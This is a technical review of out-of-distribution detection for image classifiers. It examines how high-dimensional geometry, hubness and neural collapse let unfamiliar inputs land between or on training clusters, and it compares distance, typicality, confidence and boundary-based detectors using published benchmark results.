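A small simulation could check the derivation by drawing 5,000 points from each cluster with $s = 1$ and $d = 768$ and measuring the distance from the midpoint to its 50th nearest neighbour. The table gives the predicted values, calculated from the distribution of distances. An ordinary ID point should score about 37.2, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID points should be about 38.0.

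| Distance between centres (SD) | Midpoint's expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | accepted |
| 30 | 29.5 | accepted |
| 50 | 35.1 | accepted |
| 60 | 38.6 | flagged |

With one Gaussian per class, the score is $D/s$ for the closest class. In one dimension, the midpoint between clusters at −5 and +5 scored 5, well above the threshold of 1.96. In 768 dimensions it still scores 5, but the threshold rises to about 28.9.

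### High density but almost no samples

For Gaussian clusters, more training data doesn't remove the effect. With enough data, kNN distance ranks points by their density, and the midpoint is denser than an ordinary ID point if

$$|m|^2 < s^2(d + 2\ln 2),$$

which is almost the same condition as before. If the clusters are 10 SD apart, the midpoint becomes denser than an ordinary ID point at 24 dimensions. A 95% threshold on density already accepts it at 14.

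A Gaussian is densest at its centre, but in many dimensions almost no samples fall near the centre because that region has hardly any volume. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt d$ SD from the centre, as *SCOPED* (2025) explains. In 768 dimensions, the density at the centre is about $10^{167}$ times higher than in the shell, but only about one sample in 20,000 lies within 25 SD of the centre.

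The midpoint between clusters 50 SD apart is 25 SD from both means. It is closer to each mean than nearly all of that cluster's members are, so a distance-based detector scores it as very familiar. It is still OOD because the region around it has almost no ID probability.

The region where samples fall is called the typical set. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes it as the set of points whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. A point can be outside the typical set because its density is too low or too high.

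### Which gap points the derivation covers

The exact midpoint lacks the small variations that ordinary embeddings have. The embedding of a real unfamiliar image will usually have some variation of its own, which adds to its distance from the clusters. The table compares three kinds of gap point in 768 dimensions.

| Gap point | Average squared distance from each mean | Closer than an ordinary ID point if the centres are within |
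|---|---|---|
| The exact midpoint | $\lvert m\rvert^2$ | 55 SD |
| The average of two samples, one from each cluster | $\lvert m\rvert^2 + s^2d/2$ | 39 SD |
| A member of a new cluster centred on the midpoint, with the same spread | $\lvert m\rvert^2 + s^2d$ | never |

If images of a new dog breed vary as much as those of the training breeds, they will be further from both clusters than ordinary ID images are, but they can still be hard to detect. When the training centres are 16 SD apart, a detector with one Gaussian per class flags only about 35% of the new cluster at the usual threshold. But a gap point scores as more normal than the training data only if it has less variation than that data.

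Real embeddings also vary along far fewer directions than they have numbers. The total variance within a cluster, summed over all directions, therefore replaces $s^2d$ in the condition. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers, with an SD of 1 in 20 directions and 0.1 in the rest. The total variance is 24.9 instead of 512, and the midpoint is hidden only if the centres are less than about 10 units apart, instead of 45.

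Tight clusters remove the effect. Long training can produce them by shrinking the variation within each class almost to zero, which is called neural collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that after this collapse, with $C$ classes, essentially all the variance lies in at most $C-1$ directions, the ones that separate the class means. The midpoint is then much further from the training data than ordinary ID points are. But the paper points to another weakness, which is that the directions with the most variance dominate both kNN and Mahalanobis distance, whether or not they help to separate ID from OOD inputs.

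Clusters of unequal spread make the effect stronger. *High-Dimensional Clustering via Nearest-Neighbor Asymmetry* (2023) reports that points in a spread-out cluster may find their nearest neighbours in a tighter one, because members of the spread-out cluster are so far from each other. If one cluster has an SD of 2 and the other an SD of 1, the first largely sets a shared threshold. By the same calculation, the detector can then miss the midpoint even when the centres are about 146 units apart.

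### Embeddings scaled to length one

Scaling embeddings to length one, as the standard kNN detector does, changes the condition for the effect but doesn't rule it out. Suppose every ID embedding has cosine $a$ with the direction of its class mean, and its remaining component points in a random direction. Two members of the same class then have a cosine of about $a^2$. If the angle between two class means is $\theta$, their rescaled midpoint has cosine $\cos(\theta/2)$ with each mean and about $a\cos(\theta/2)$ with the members of each class.

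On the unit sphere, a higher cosine means a shorter distance, so the midpoint is closer than an ordinary ID point if

$$\cos(\theta/2) > a.$$

When two class means are at right angles, the midpoint is closer to the members of each class than they are to each other if $a$ is below 0.71. With $a = 0.6$, members of a class are about 1.13 apart and the midpoint is 1.07 from them. With $a = 0.9$, the members are 0.62 apart and the midpoint is 0.85 away, so a detector can find it. Standard ResNet embeddings contain no negative numbers, so the angle between two class means can't exceed 90° and the limit on $a$ is at least 0.71.

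Variation again makes a gap point easier to detect. If the class means are at right angles, the rescaled average of two actual embeddings, one from each class, has a cosine of only $a^2/\sqrt2$ with other members of those classes. It is therefore further from them than ordinary ID points are, whatever the value of $a$.

### Hubs

The same geometry produces hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 Gaussian points and counted how often each was one of another point's five nearest neighbours. This count had almost no correlation with distance from the mean in 3 dimensions (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation in 20 (−0.88), where the points closest to the mean were hubs.

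A formula that Shigeto, Shimbo and Matsumoto (2018), in *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification*, use to explain hubs shows how large the advantage is. Take two points whose squared distances from the mean differ by $\gamma$ standard deviations of that quantity. The expected difference in their squared distances to other points is

$$\Delta = \gamma s^2\sqrt{2d}.$$

In 768 dimensions, the midpoint of two clusters 10 SD apart has a $\gamma$ of 19 compared with an ordinary ID point. Even a very central training sample might have a $\gamma$ of only 3 or 4.

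The middle of a dataset is not always close to every point. When data form several clusters, hubs tend to lie near the mean of their own cluster. In a set of 2,000 handwritten digits described by 216 features, Radovanović and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between hubness and distance from the closest cluster mean, but only −0.11 between hubness and distance from the overall mean. A midpoint can act like a hub only if it is close enough to the cluster means.

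The digits also support the point that hubness depends more on how many directions the data really vary in than on the number of features. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values of each feature independently, which kept the number of features but destroyed the relationships between them. The skewness of the neighbour counts, their measure of hubness, rose from 0.83 to 5.49.

Modern image embeddings vary in enough directions to have hubs. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured hubness in four image networks with two statistics. The first is how many times more often the top 1% of points appear as neighbours than the average point does. The second is the share of points that are not among the five nearest neighbours of any other point. Without hubness, the first would be slightly above 2 and the second below 1%.

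| Network | Numbers in embedding | Top 1%, CIFAR-10 | Never a neighbour, CIFAR-10 | Top 1%, ImageNet | Never a neighbour, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 10.4 times | 21% | 12.6 times | 20% |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 9.0 times | 22% | 5.7 times | 20% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 6.5 times | 14% | 4.4 times | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 9.0 times | 24% | 8.0 times | 20% |

Scaling the embeddings to length one only partly helped. Across all the datasets and networks, it lowered the average of the first statistic from 8.8 to 6.0 and that of the second from 20% to 12%. Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove in *Hubs and Hyperspheres* that points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs. But an even spread would also destroy the clusters, so embeddings that keep their classes apart tend to keep some hubness too.

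These measurements cover ordinary images, so they show that central points attract neighbours in real embeddings, but they don't show where gap points fall.

### Moving images towards the centre

*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) comes closer to a direct test. It studies a common way of checking whether generated images look real. The method draws a ball around each real image that reaches its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and accepts a generated image that falls in any ball. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with a separate threshold for each training point.

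They prove that if the real data lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the balls cover almost everything inside the sphere and almost nothing outside it. The proof uses the fact that two random points on such a sphere are usually about $\sqrt2$ times the radius apart. A ball that large, centred on the surface, covers more than half of the interior. In high dimensions, the part of the interior that no ball covers is a negligible share of the volume.

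The theorem assumes that the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. With unlimited data, the balls would shrink onto the surface of a hollow cluster and leave its interior uncovered. Enough data would therefore solve the problem for a hollow cluster, but not for a Gaussian one.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed also tested real photographs, using VGG16 embeddings of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They moved the embeddings towards or away from their overall mean, and the test accepted far more of those moved inwards. They then changed the contrast of the images themselves, and the test accepted more images at 40% of normal contrast than at normal contrast. This fits the derivation, since low-contrast images have less variation than the data they are compared with. But these results concern movement towards the overall mean, which isn't necessarily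 the midpoint between two clusters.

### Testing for distances that are too small

Since the midpoint is unusually close to the data, a detector can flag scores that are too low as well as scores that are too high. In the simulation with 768 dimensions, 95% of ID points should score between about 36.2 and 38.1. A two-sided test with these limits flags the midpoint between clusters 10 SD apart, which scores 26.3. It still misses the midpoint when the centres are roughly 53 to 59 SD apart, because the midpoint then scores about the same as an ordinary ID point.

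A two-sided test can also fix the detector that fits a single Gaussian to all the data. In the one-dimensional example with clusters at −5 and +5, the midpoint scores 0, while about 97.5% of ID points score above 0.6. A lower limit of 0.6 would therefore flag the midpoint, but it would also flag the remaining ID points, which lie close to the overall mean.

Salvy and colleagues' method for evaluating generated images uses a two-sided check. It first rescales the distances between real images so that each image has about the same average distance to its neighbours. It then calculates how much rescaling a generated image would need, and rejects the image if that amount is much larger or much smaller than its real neighbours needed.

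One test of the new method used real and generated points that lay on separate spheres around two centres. In high dimensions, every standard metric wrongly found some overlap, as did a symmetric version by Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed that works for a single sphere. The new method correctly found none, but it needed two neighbourhood sizes. With only one, it still failed where the distances to generated points happened to match those between real points. On a separate benchmark of 30 synthetic tests, it raised the highest number passed by any measure of realism from 18 to 23. These tests concern generated images, and the work doesn't include an OOD detection benchmark.

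For models that estimate density, the corresponding method is the typicality test, which flags an input if its log-density is far above or below the average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) motivates the test with the example of a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one. With enough data, the test works unless the typical set of the OOD inputs lies inside the model's typical set.

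Several later methods, including those in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) and *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024), apply the idea to models that turn images into a single Gaussian cloud. They check how much an input's distance from the centre differs from the expected distance. A classifier's embeddings would need a separate shell for each cluster.

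Typicality is harder to use on one input than on a group, because a single ID point's score can vary a lot. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that nobody had yet made it work for single inputs from general distributions. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) combines typicality with a test based on the gradient of the log-likelihood, because each can miss inputs that the other detects. In high dimensions, typicality detects a point at the centre of a Gaussian, which the gradient test misses because the gradient there is zero. For inputs from a certain truncated distribution, only the gradient test works.

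*Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2024) tries to make typicality work for single images by scoring each image together with its ten nearest neighbours from the test set. The score adds up the squared deviations of the image and its neighbours from typical values in each direction. The table shows AUROC for a CIFAR-100 network, with all three scores computed on the same embeddings.

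| OOD set | kNN distance | Mahalanobis distance | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.828 | 0.818 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.755 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.779 |
| Caltech-256 | 0.733 | 0.768 | 0.765 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.770 |

With Caltech-256 as the training set, all three scores were close to chance on most OOD sets. With house numbers as the OOD set, typicality scored 0.518 and kNN distance scored 0.535.

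The gains on CIFAR-100 probably don't come from catching points that are too central. In each direction, the score compares the squared distance from the class mean with its average. A squared distance can't fall below zero, so it can be far above its average but never far below it. For a Gaussian class, the exact centre contributes 0.5 per direction and an ordinary member contributes 1 on average, so the centre looks more normal. Adding up the squared distances first and then comparing the total with its expected value would flag the centre. The typicality score also used other test images, which the two baselines didn't.

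### Using fewer directions

A detector can also avoid the problem by measuring distance only in the directions that separate the classes. This keeps the distance between the centres but removes most of the variation within each cluster. With ten round clusters, the class means span at most nine directions. A detector that uses only those directions can miss the midpoint between two clusters when their centres are up to about $2\sqrt9 = 6$ SD apart, compared with about 55 SD when it uses all 768 dimensions.

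In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) train a network so that each class prediction depends only on the embedding entries that contribute most to that class. They then run an ordinary kNN detector on the resulting embeddings. Compared with running kNN on a normally trained network, this lowered average FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, the average fell from 58.34% to 50.10% on near OOD sets and from 18.50% to 14.99% on far ones.

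To explain the gains, they prove a bound on how well kNN distance can separate dense ID regions from the rest. With $N$ training points and $m$ dimensions, the bound includes an error term that grows like

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + k^{-1/2}.$$

For $k = 50$ and $N = 50{,}000$, the first part is 0.50 in 10 dimensions and 0.99 in 512. The theorem gives only a lower limit on the separation, so a large error term doesn't prove that kNN will fail. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions either, because the new training method may also have made the clusters tighter.

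*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and adds a second score to a Mahalanobis detector. The new score measures distance in 16 directions chosen separately for each class, using that class's own covariance. With a ResNet-50, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 78.2% on near OOD sets. With 16 random directions per class, it reached 74.5%, no better than the Mahalanobis detector alone. Replacing the new score with a distance that used each class's covariance in all directions gave 75.6%. Using fewer directions therefore helps only if they are chosen well.

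Using too few directions can also make a detector miss unfamiliar inputs. If an input differs from the training data only in the directions that the detector ignores, its projection can land in the middle of a cluster. Consistent with this, Ghosal and colleagues found that a medium-sized subset of entries worked best.

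## Where trained networks place unfamiliar inputs

The embedding of an unfamiliar image can land in a gap between clusters, inside a cluster, or off to one side of them all. For a dog-breed classifier, a horse is an outside point in size, but its embedding may still land between two breeds or inside one if the network tells breeds apart by coat and ear shape.

### Embeddings that stay near the starting point

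An early account of where unfamiliar inputs go came from Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that trained networks put OOD inputs close to a single point, while ID embeddings lie further from it. They estimated this point, $F^*$, by averaging the embeddings of random-noise images, and flagged an input if its embedding $F(x)$ was too close:

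$$\text{FSSD}(x) = \lVert F(x) - F^* \rVert.$$

A low score means unfamiliar here, which is the reverse of kNN distance.

Their explanation starts with an untrained network, whose random weights put nearly every input in the same place. Training then moves the embeddings of the training images apart so that the classifier can separate the classes. Other inputs pass through the same weights, so their embeddings move too. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of training image $x_m$, the embedding of any input $x$ moves at the rate

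$$\frac{dF_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_m \Theta_t(x, x_m)\, g_m, \qquad \Theta_t(x,x_m) = \frac{\partial F_t(x)}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{\partial F_t(x_m)}{\partial \theta}^{\top},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. $\Theta_t$ measures how similarly the two embeddings respond to a change in the weights. An input with little similarity to any training image hardly moves, so it stays near $F^*$. Huang and colleagues watched this happen in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Pictures of clothing started in the same place as the digits, moved more slowly and ended up near the starting point.

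The equation also shows how an input could end up in a gap. Suppose that throughout training, a beagle's similarity to each training image is the average of a chihuahua's and a great dane's. If all three embeddings start at the same point, the beagle's moves at the average of the other two velocities and finishes halfway between them. If its similarities match the chihuahua's instead, it finishes at the chihuahua's embedding. Real similarities won't be this exact, but the equation suggests that an input that shares features with two classes will tend to land between them, while one that shares features with none will tend to stay where it began.

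Huang and colleagues tested their score on seven benchmarks, including bacterial DNA and photographs of faces, and it beat the alternatives on almost all of them. On two large face datasets, its AUROC was about 5 points higher. However, the final detector combined distances from several layers, and Huang and colleagues chose the layer weights using 1,000 validation images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. A user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect couldn't choose the weights this way.

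### Neural collapse and the distance to a midpoint

Neural collapse, the shrinking of class clusters during long training, also arranges the clusters very regularly. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 in networks that kept training long after they classified every training image correctly. The class means become equally far from one another, and equally far from the global mean, the average of all training embeddings. The classifier's weight vector for each class comes to point in the direction from the global mean to that class's mean.

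With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two class means, seen from the global mean, is $-1/(C-1)$. If each mean is at distance $R$ from the global mean, the midpoint of two class means is therefore at distance

$$R\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(C-1)}}$$

from both. For ten classes this is about $0.75R$, and for a thousand it is about $0.71R$. Of all the points in the convex hull of the class means, the global mean is the furthest from its nearest class mean, at distance $R$.

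Tight clusters make points between them easy to flag. If members of a class are typically $0.1R$ from their mean, two of them are about $0.14R$ apart, while the midpoint between two classes is five times that distance from either class. A midpoint can be closer to the data than ordinary ID points are, as in the high-dimensional examples, only if class members are typically more than $0.75R$ from their own mean. Collapse also gives every cluster roughly the same spread, so one threshold works for all of them.

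Real networks approach this arrangement without reaching it. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) found that early in training, after 50 epochs (passes through the data), ID embeddings in a CIFAR-10 network already pointed towards the weight vector of their class more closely than embeddings of house numbers did. A detector based on this alignment and on embedding length reached an AUROC of 94.4% at that stage, compared with 91.3% for classifier confidence.

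Gaps between clusters are narrower than in the ideal case for two reasons. First, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* notes that collapse often occurs on the training images but not on test images. Users set a detector's threshold on held-out ID images, so it may need to be higher than the tight training clusters suggest. Second, the clusters aren't perfectly evenly spaced. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, measured the angles between weight vectors in five networks. Most were close to the ideal, but in networks with many classes, the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together. A third breed would probably land in the gap between two similar breeds, which is narrower than average.

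### Near the origin but to one side of the clusters

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) proposed a further property of neural collapse for OOD inputs. As training goes on, the average OOD embedding becomes nearly perpendicular to every class mean, with angles measured from the origin (the vector of zeros). They observed this in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD sets. An embedding perpendicular to every class mean lands at the origin when projected onto the directions that separate the classes. In their plots of the transformer's embeddings, the class clusters surround a central cloud of OOD images.

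This seems to conflict with evidence that OOD embeddings stand out in the directions that the projection removes. In 38 of 40 tests on networks with ordinary training, *Beyond the Class Subspace* found that OOD embeddings were longer on average than ID embeddings in those directions.

Both findings can hold for the same embedding. Suppose a network has embeddings of three numbers and three tight classes, centred at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two directions in the plane through these centres are enough to separate the classes. An unfamiliar image that produces only a weak response might have the embedding (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Along those two directions, it is exactly at the centre of the three clusters. But its entries add up to 0.3, while those of every training embedding add up to about 1, so it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, on the side towards the origin.

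Standard ResNet embeddings contain no negative numbers, so the origin is at a corner of the space and all the training data lies to one side of it. An embedding near the origin can therefore be an outside point in the full space even if it looks like a gap point in a plot of the class directions.

The table shows how far four positions are from the nearest class mean, first in the two class directions and then in all four directions. The last column is the NECO score, $\lVert Ph\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$, where $h$ is the embedding and $P$ projects it onto the class directions. A low score indicates an unfamiliar input.

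| Embedding | Distance, class directions | Distance, all directions | NECO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), a midpoint | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0), a weak response | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0.5), a class mean shifted in the fourth entry | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A distance restricted to the class directions misses the shift in the last row. Ordinary kNN distance includes it, but only in proportion to its size, so a shift of 0.05 would barely change the score. Mahalanobis distance magnifies the shift by measuring it in standard deviations. If ID embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the fourth entry, a shift of 0.5 is 50 standard deviations. A residual score depends only on this shift because it measures only the embedding's length outside the main directions of the training data.

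*Beyond the Class Subspace* explains why Mahalanobis distance can still fail here. When the training data hardly vary in a direction, dividing by their variance becomes unstable, so users first add a small constant to every variance. The constant limits how much the distance can magnify a shift in that direction. If training has shrunk both ID and OOD embeddings in the directions outside the class subspace, the OOD embeddings can be longer in those directions in nearly every test and still not stand out.

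The amount of information in the remaining directions varies widely. Ben Ammar and colleagues found that a residual score alone had an average AUROC of 97.7% for the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, but only 59.2% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, the ResNet-18 scored 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

The theorem about the origin covers only the average OOD embedding, and individual embeddings can lie far from that average on opposite sides. The plots show individual images near the centre, but they use only two directions, and separating ten classes takes nine. An image that looks central in the plots could therefore lie far from the centre in the other directions.

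NECO's benchmark results depend on both geometry and the largest logit, which is the highest raw class score before the network converts scores to probabilities. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the ratio alone had an average FPR95 of 33.8%, about the same as the 33.1% for the largest logit. Multiplying the two reduced the average to 27.5%, the best of the 14 scores compared. But Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of projected directions separately for each OOD set, so a user without examples of the OOD inputs can expect somewhat worse results.

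### Embeddings that land on a cluster

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show OOD images landing on a training cluster, where no distance score can pick them out. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. In a plot of the two main directions, the dogs covered almost the same area as the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur, legs or faces, which dogs also have, so its training didn't reward the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

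The embedding's position depends on both the new image and the classes in the training set. The same dog's embedding might fall in a gap between training clusters if the network had also learned to separate cats from foxes and wolves.

To estimate how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate ID from OOD embeddings using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. They tested it on new images and treated the gap between its AUROC and 100% as error that no detector could remove. They used ImageNet networks and three OOD sets: textures, photographs of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-style pictures of other classes. On ImageNet-OOD, the gap was still over 5% for the largest network they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which had trained on a huge collection of internet images.

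However, the oracle is linear, so it doesn't set a strict limit. Suppose two tight ID clusters lie at −5 and +5 on a line and all the OOD inputs land at 0. A linear score either rises or falls along the line, so it ranks one cluster above the OOD inputs and the other below, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Nearest-neighbour distance separates the same points perfectly. Some of what the oracle counts as overlap could therefore be points between clusters that a distance score would find. This can't explain the dogs, because Mahalanobis distance also missed them.

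The second kind of error that Li and colleagues measured comes from irrelevant directions. They found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD embeddings and computed Mahalanobis distance in only the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the transformers it removed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. But the best directions differed between OOD sets. The 32 that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures, plants and animals, so a user who knows only the ID data can't tell which directions to keep.

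### Classifier confidence compared with distance

The usual alternative to distance is the classifier's confidence, the highest probability it assigns to any class. Confidence is lowest near the boundaries between classes, and in a collapsed network those boundaries run through the gaps between clusters. However, an embedding far beyond a cluster, on the side away from the boundaries, gets higher confidence than embeddings in the cluster, so confidence doesn't fall with distance from the data.

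Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, turn this idea into a score called fDBD. For each class $c$ other than the predicted class $\hat c$, they calculate how far the embedding $z$ is from the boundary between the two:

$$d_c(z) = \frac{\lvert (w_{\hat c}-w_c)^{\top} z + b_{\hat c}-b_c\rvert}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert},$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and biases. They average this distance over the classes and divide by the embedding's distance from the mean of the training data. They divide because embeddings further from the mean tend to be further from the boundaries too, whether they are ID or OOD.

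The next table shows four scores for the network with embeddings of four numbers. The confidence score uses logits equal to ten times the matching entries of the embedding. The angle score is the cosine between the predicted class's weight vector and the embedding's offset from the global mean. It is the main part of NCI, Liu and Qin's 2023 detector.

| Embedding | Distance to nearest class mean | Confidence | fDBD | Angle score |
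|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0), a class mean | 0 | 100% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), a midpoint | 0.71 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0), a weak response | 0.91 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0.5), a class mean shifted in the fourth entry | 0.50 | 100% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0), twice as far out | 1.00 | 100% | 0.82 | 0.94 |

An input counts as unfamiliar when its distance is high or when any of the other scores is low. With a distance threshold of 0.8, which a network with loose clusters might need, the detector accepts the midpoint and flags the far point at (2, 0, 0, 0). Confidence flags the midpoint and accepts the far point. fDBD and the angle score also rank the midpoint as clearly less familiar than the far point, so they share the strengths and weaknesses of confidence, although they respond to the shift in the fourth entry. NCI also adds a bonus for long embeddings,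 which helps it flag weak responses but makes the far point look more familiar.

Low confidence can reveal a gap between two clusters only if the clusters belong to different classes. If the first two clusters were chihuahuas and great danes, both in the class "dog", and that class had a single logit equal to ten times the sum of the first two entries, the confidence at their midpoint would be close to 100%. There would be no class boundary between the clusters, so only distance could reveal the gap.

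Confidence-based detectors also raise false alarms in the gaps between training clusters, because some ID images belong there. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that networks are much less certain about them than about other ID images. Confidence-based scores distinguished these multi-object photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6.

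Pearce and colleagues tried to measure which weakness causes more detection error. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as OOD sets. They compared a confidence score, based on how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, with a density score from a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the embeddings. They used the density score's improvement over the confidence score to estimate the error caused by embeddings that land in confident regions away from the training data, and attributed the remaining error to overlap between OOD and training embeddings. The table shows AUROC in percent.

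| Training data | Confidence | Density | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 99.5 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7 | 98.5 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 7.4 |

On average, confident regions away from the data account for a loss of 4.2 points, and overlap accounts for a loss of 7.4. The overlap figure is accurate only if the mixture describes the ID data accurately, so it is probably somewhat too high. If one Gaussian in the mixture covered two clusters, the points it missed in the gap between them would count as overlap.

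Confidence detects unfamiliar images better than the far point in the example suggests, because these images seldom produce such long embeddings. Pearce and colleagues describe a deep network as a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. In a small network trained on three digits, six plotted sample digits had embeddings of length 8.1 to 10.0, while four pictures of clothing had embeddings of length 1.3 to 3.9. The network's confidence was below 70% for three of the clothing pictures, but reached 99% for the one with the longest embedding. Pearce and colleagues also fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier, and the patterns it was most confident about looked like noisy digits.

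The arrangement of the class boundaries also affects how well a network's confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. When Pearce and colleagues fixed a network's weight vectors in an evenly spaced pattern before training, its confidence separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 98.9%. With three uneven patterns, the AUROC was between 69.5% and 73.6%, even though all the networks classified at least 99% of the digits correctly.

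Liu and Qin compared confidence, distance and fDBD on a single CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, averaging over house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60.8% | 90.1% | 0.53 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 36.4% | 87.0% | 2.83 ms |
| kNN distance | 33.7% | 94.2% | 1.95 ms |
| fDBD | 31.1% | 94.2% | 0.53 ms |

fDBD is about as accurate as kNN distance and adds almost nothing to the running time. Their accuracy was also similar on a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, with an average FPR95 of 11.9% for fDBD and 12.2% for kNN. Similar averages don't mean that the two scores miss the same images, since the example shows them disagreeing about both the midpoint and the far point.

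Combining a confidence score with a distance score should help when the two fail on different inputs. When Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to a confidence score, detection improved for some networks on textures, but not clearly on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. A combined score can't separate unfamiliar inputs from training inputs when their embeddings overlap, because the classifier calculates its confidence from the same embedding.

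### How training changes the geometry

Recent studies disagree about whether tighter clusters improve OOD detection. *A Systematic Analysis* cites experiments by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training. Stronger collapse made OOD inputs easier to detect, but the networks handled shifted data less well. Ray, by contrast, added CenterLoss, a penalty on each embedding's distance from its class mean, to a CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy improved, but average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray says AUROC fell because the penalty narrows the margins between classes and distorts the covariance used in the Mahalanobis score.

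Both results can be right, because tightening the clusters also changes where unfamiliar inputs land. Detection gets easier if these inputs stay in the gaps while the ID clusters shrink. But if training removes the features that separated them from a class, they move onto that class's cluster, and the emptier gaps don't help detect them. The drop Ray measured is also small and comes from one network and three OOD sets.

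The degree of collapse also affects which detector works best. Across the networks in *A Systematic Analysis*, scores based on class means or boundaries did better when the embeddings were more collapsed and better aligned with the classifier's weights, while scores based on gradients or on the shape of the whole data cloud did better when collapse was weaker. A simple model trained on one architecture shortlisted detectors for networks of another, given eight measurements of collapse and no OOD data. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice, although a user would still have to pick one from the shortlist.

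Training on a wide range of images reduces overlap, because the network learns features that its final classes don't need. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, the density score's average AUROC rounded to 100.0%. But they used five other datasets, including satellite images, flowers and pets, which are easy to tell apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. Li and colleagues still found overlap on harder OOD sets, even in a much larger network.

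Training on only one kind of image has the opposite effect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* studied eight such datasets, including tissue samples, satellite images and rocks. Every image in a tissue dataset shows tissue, so features that identify tissue in general don't help separate the classes, and training tends to discard them. A picture from a different source can then land near a cluster. Starting from a broadly pretrained network didn't prevent this, because fine-tuning on one kind of image gradually reduced the number of directions in which the embeddings varied.

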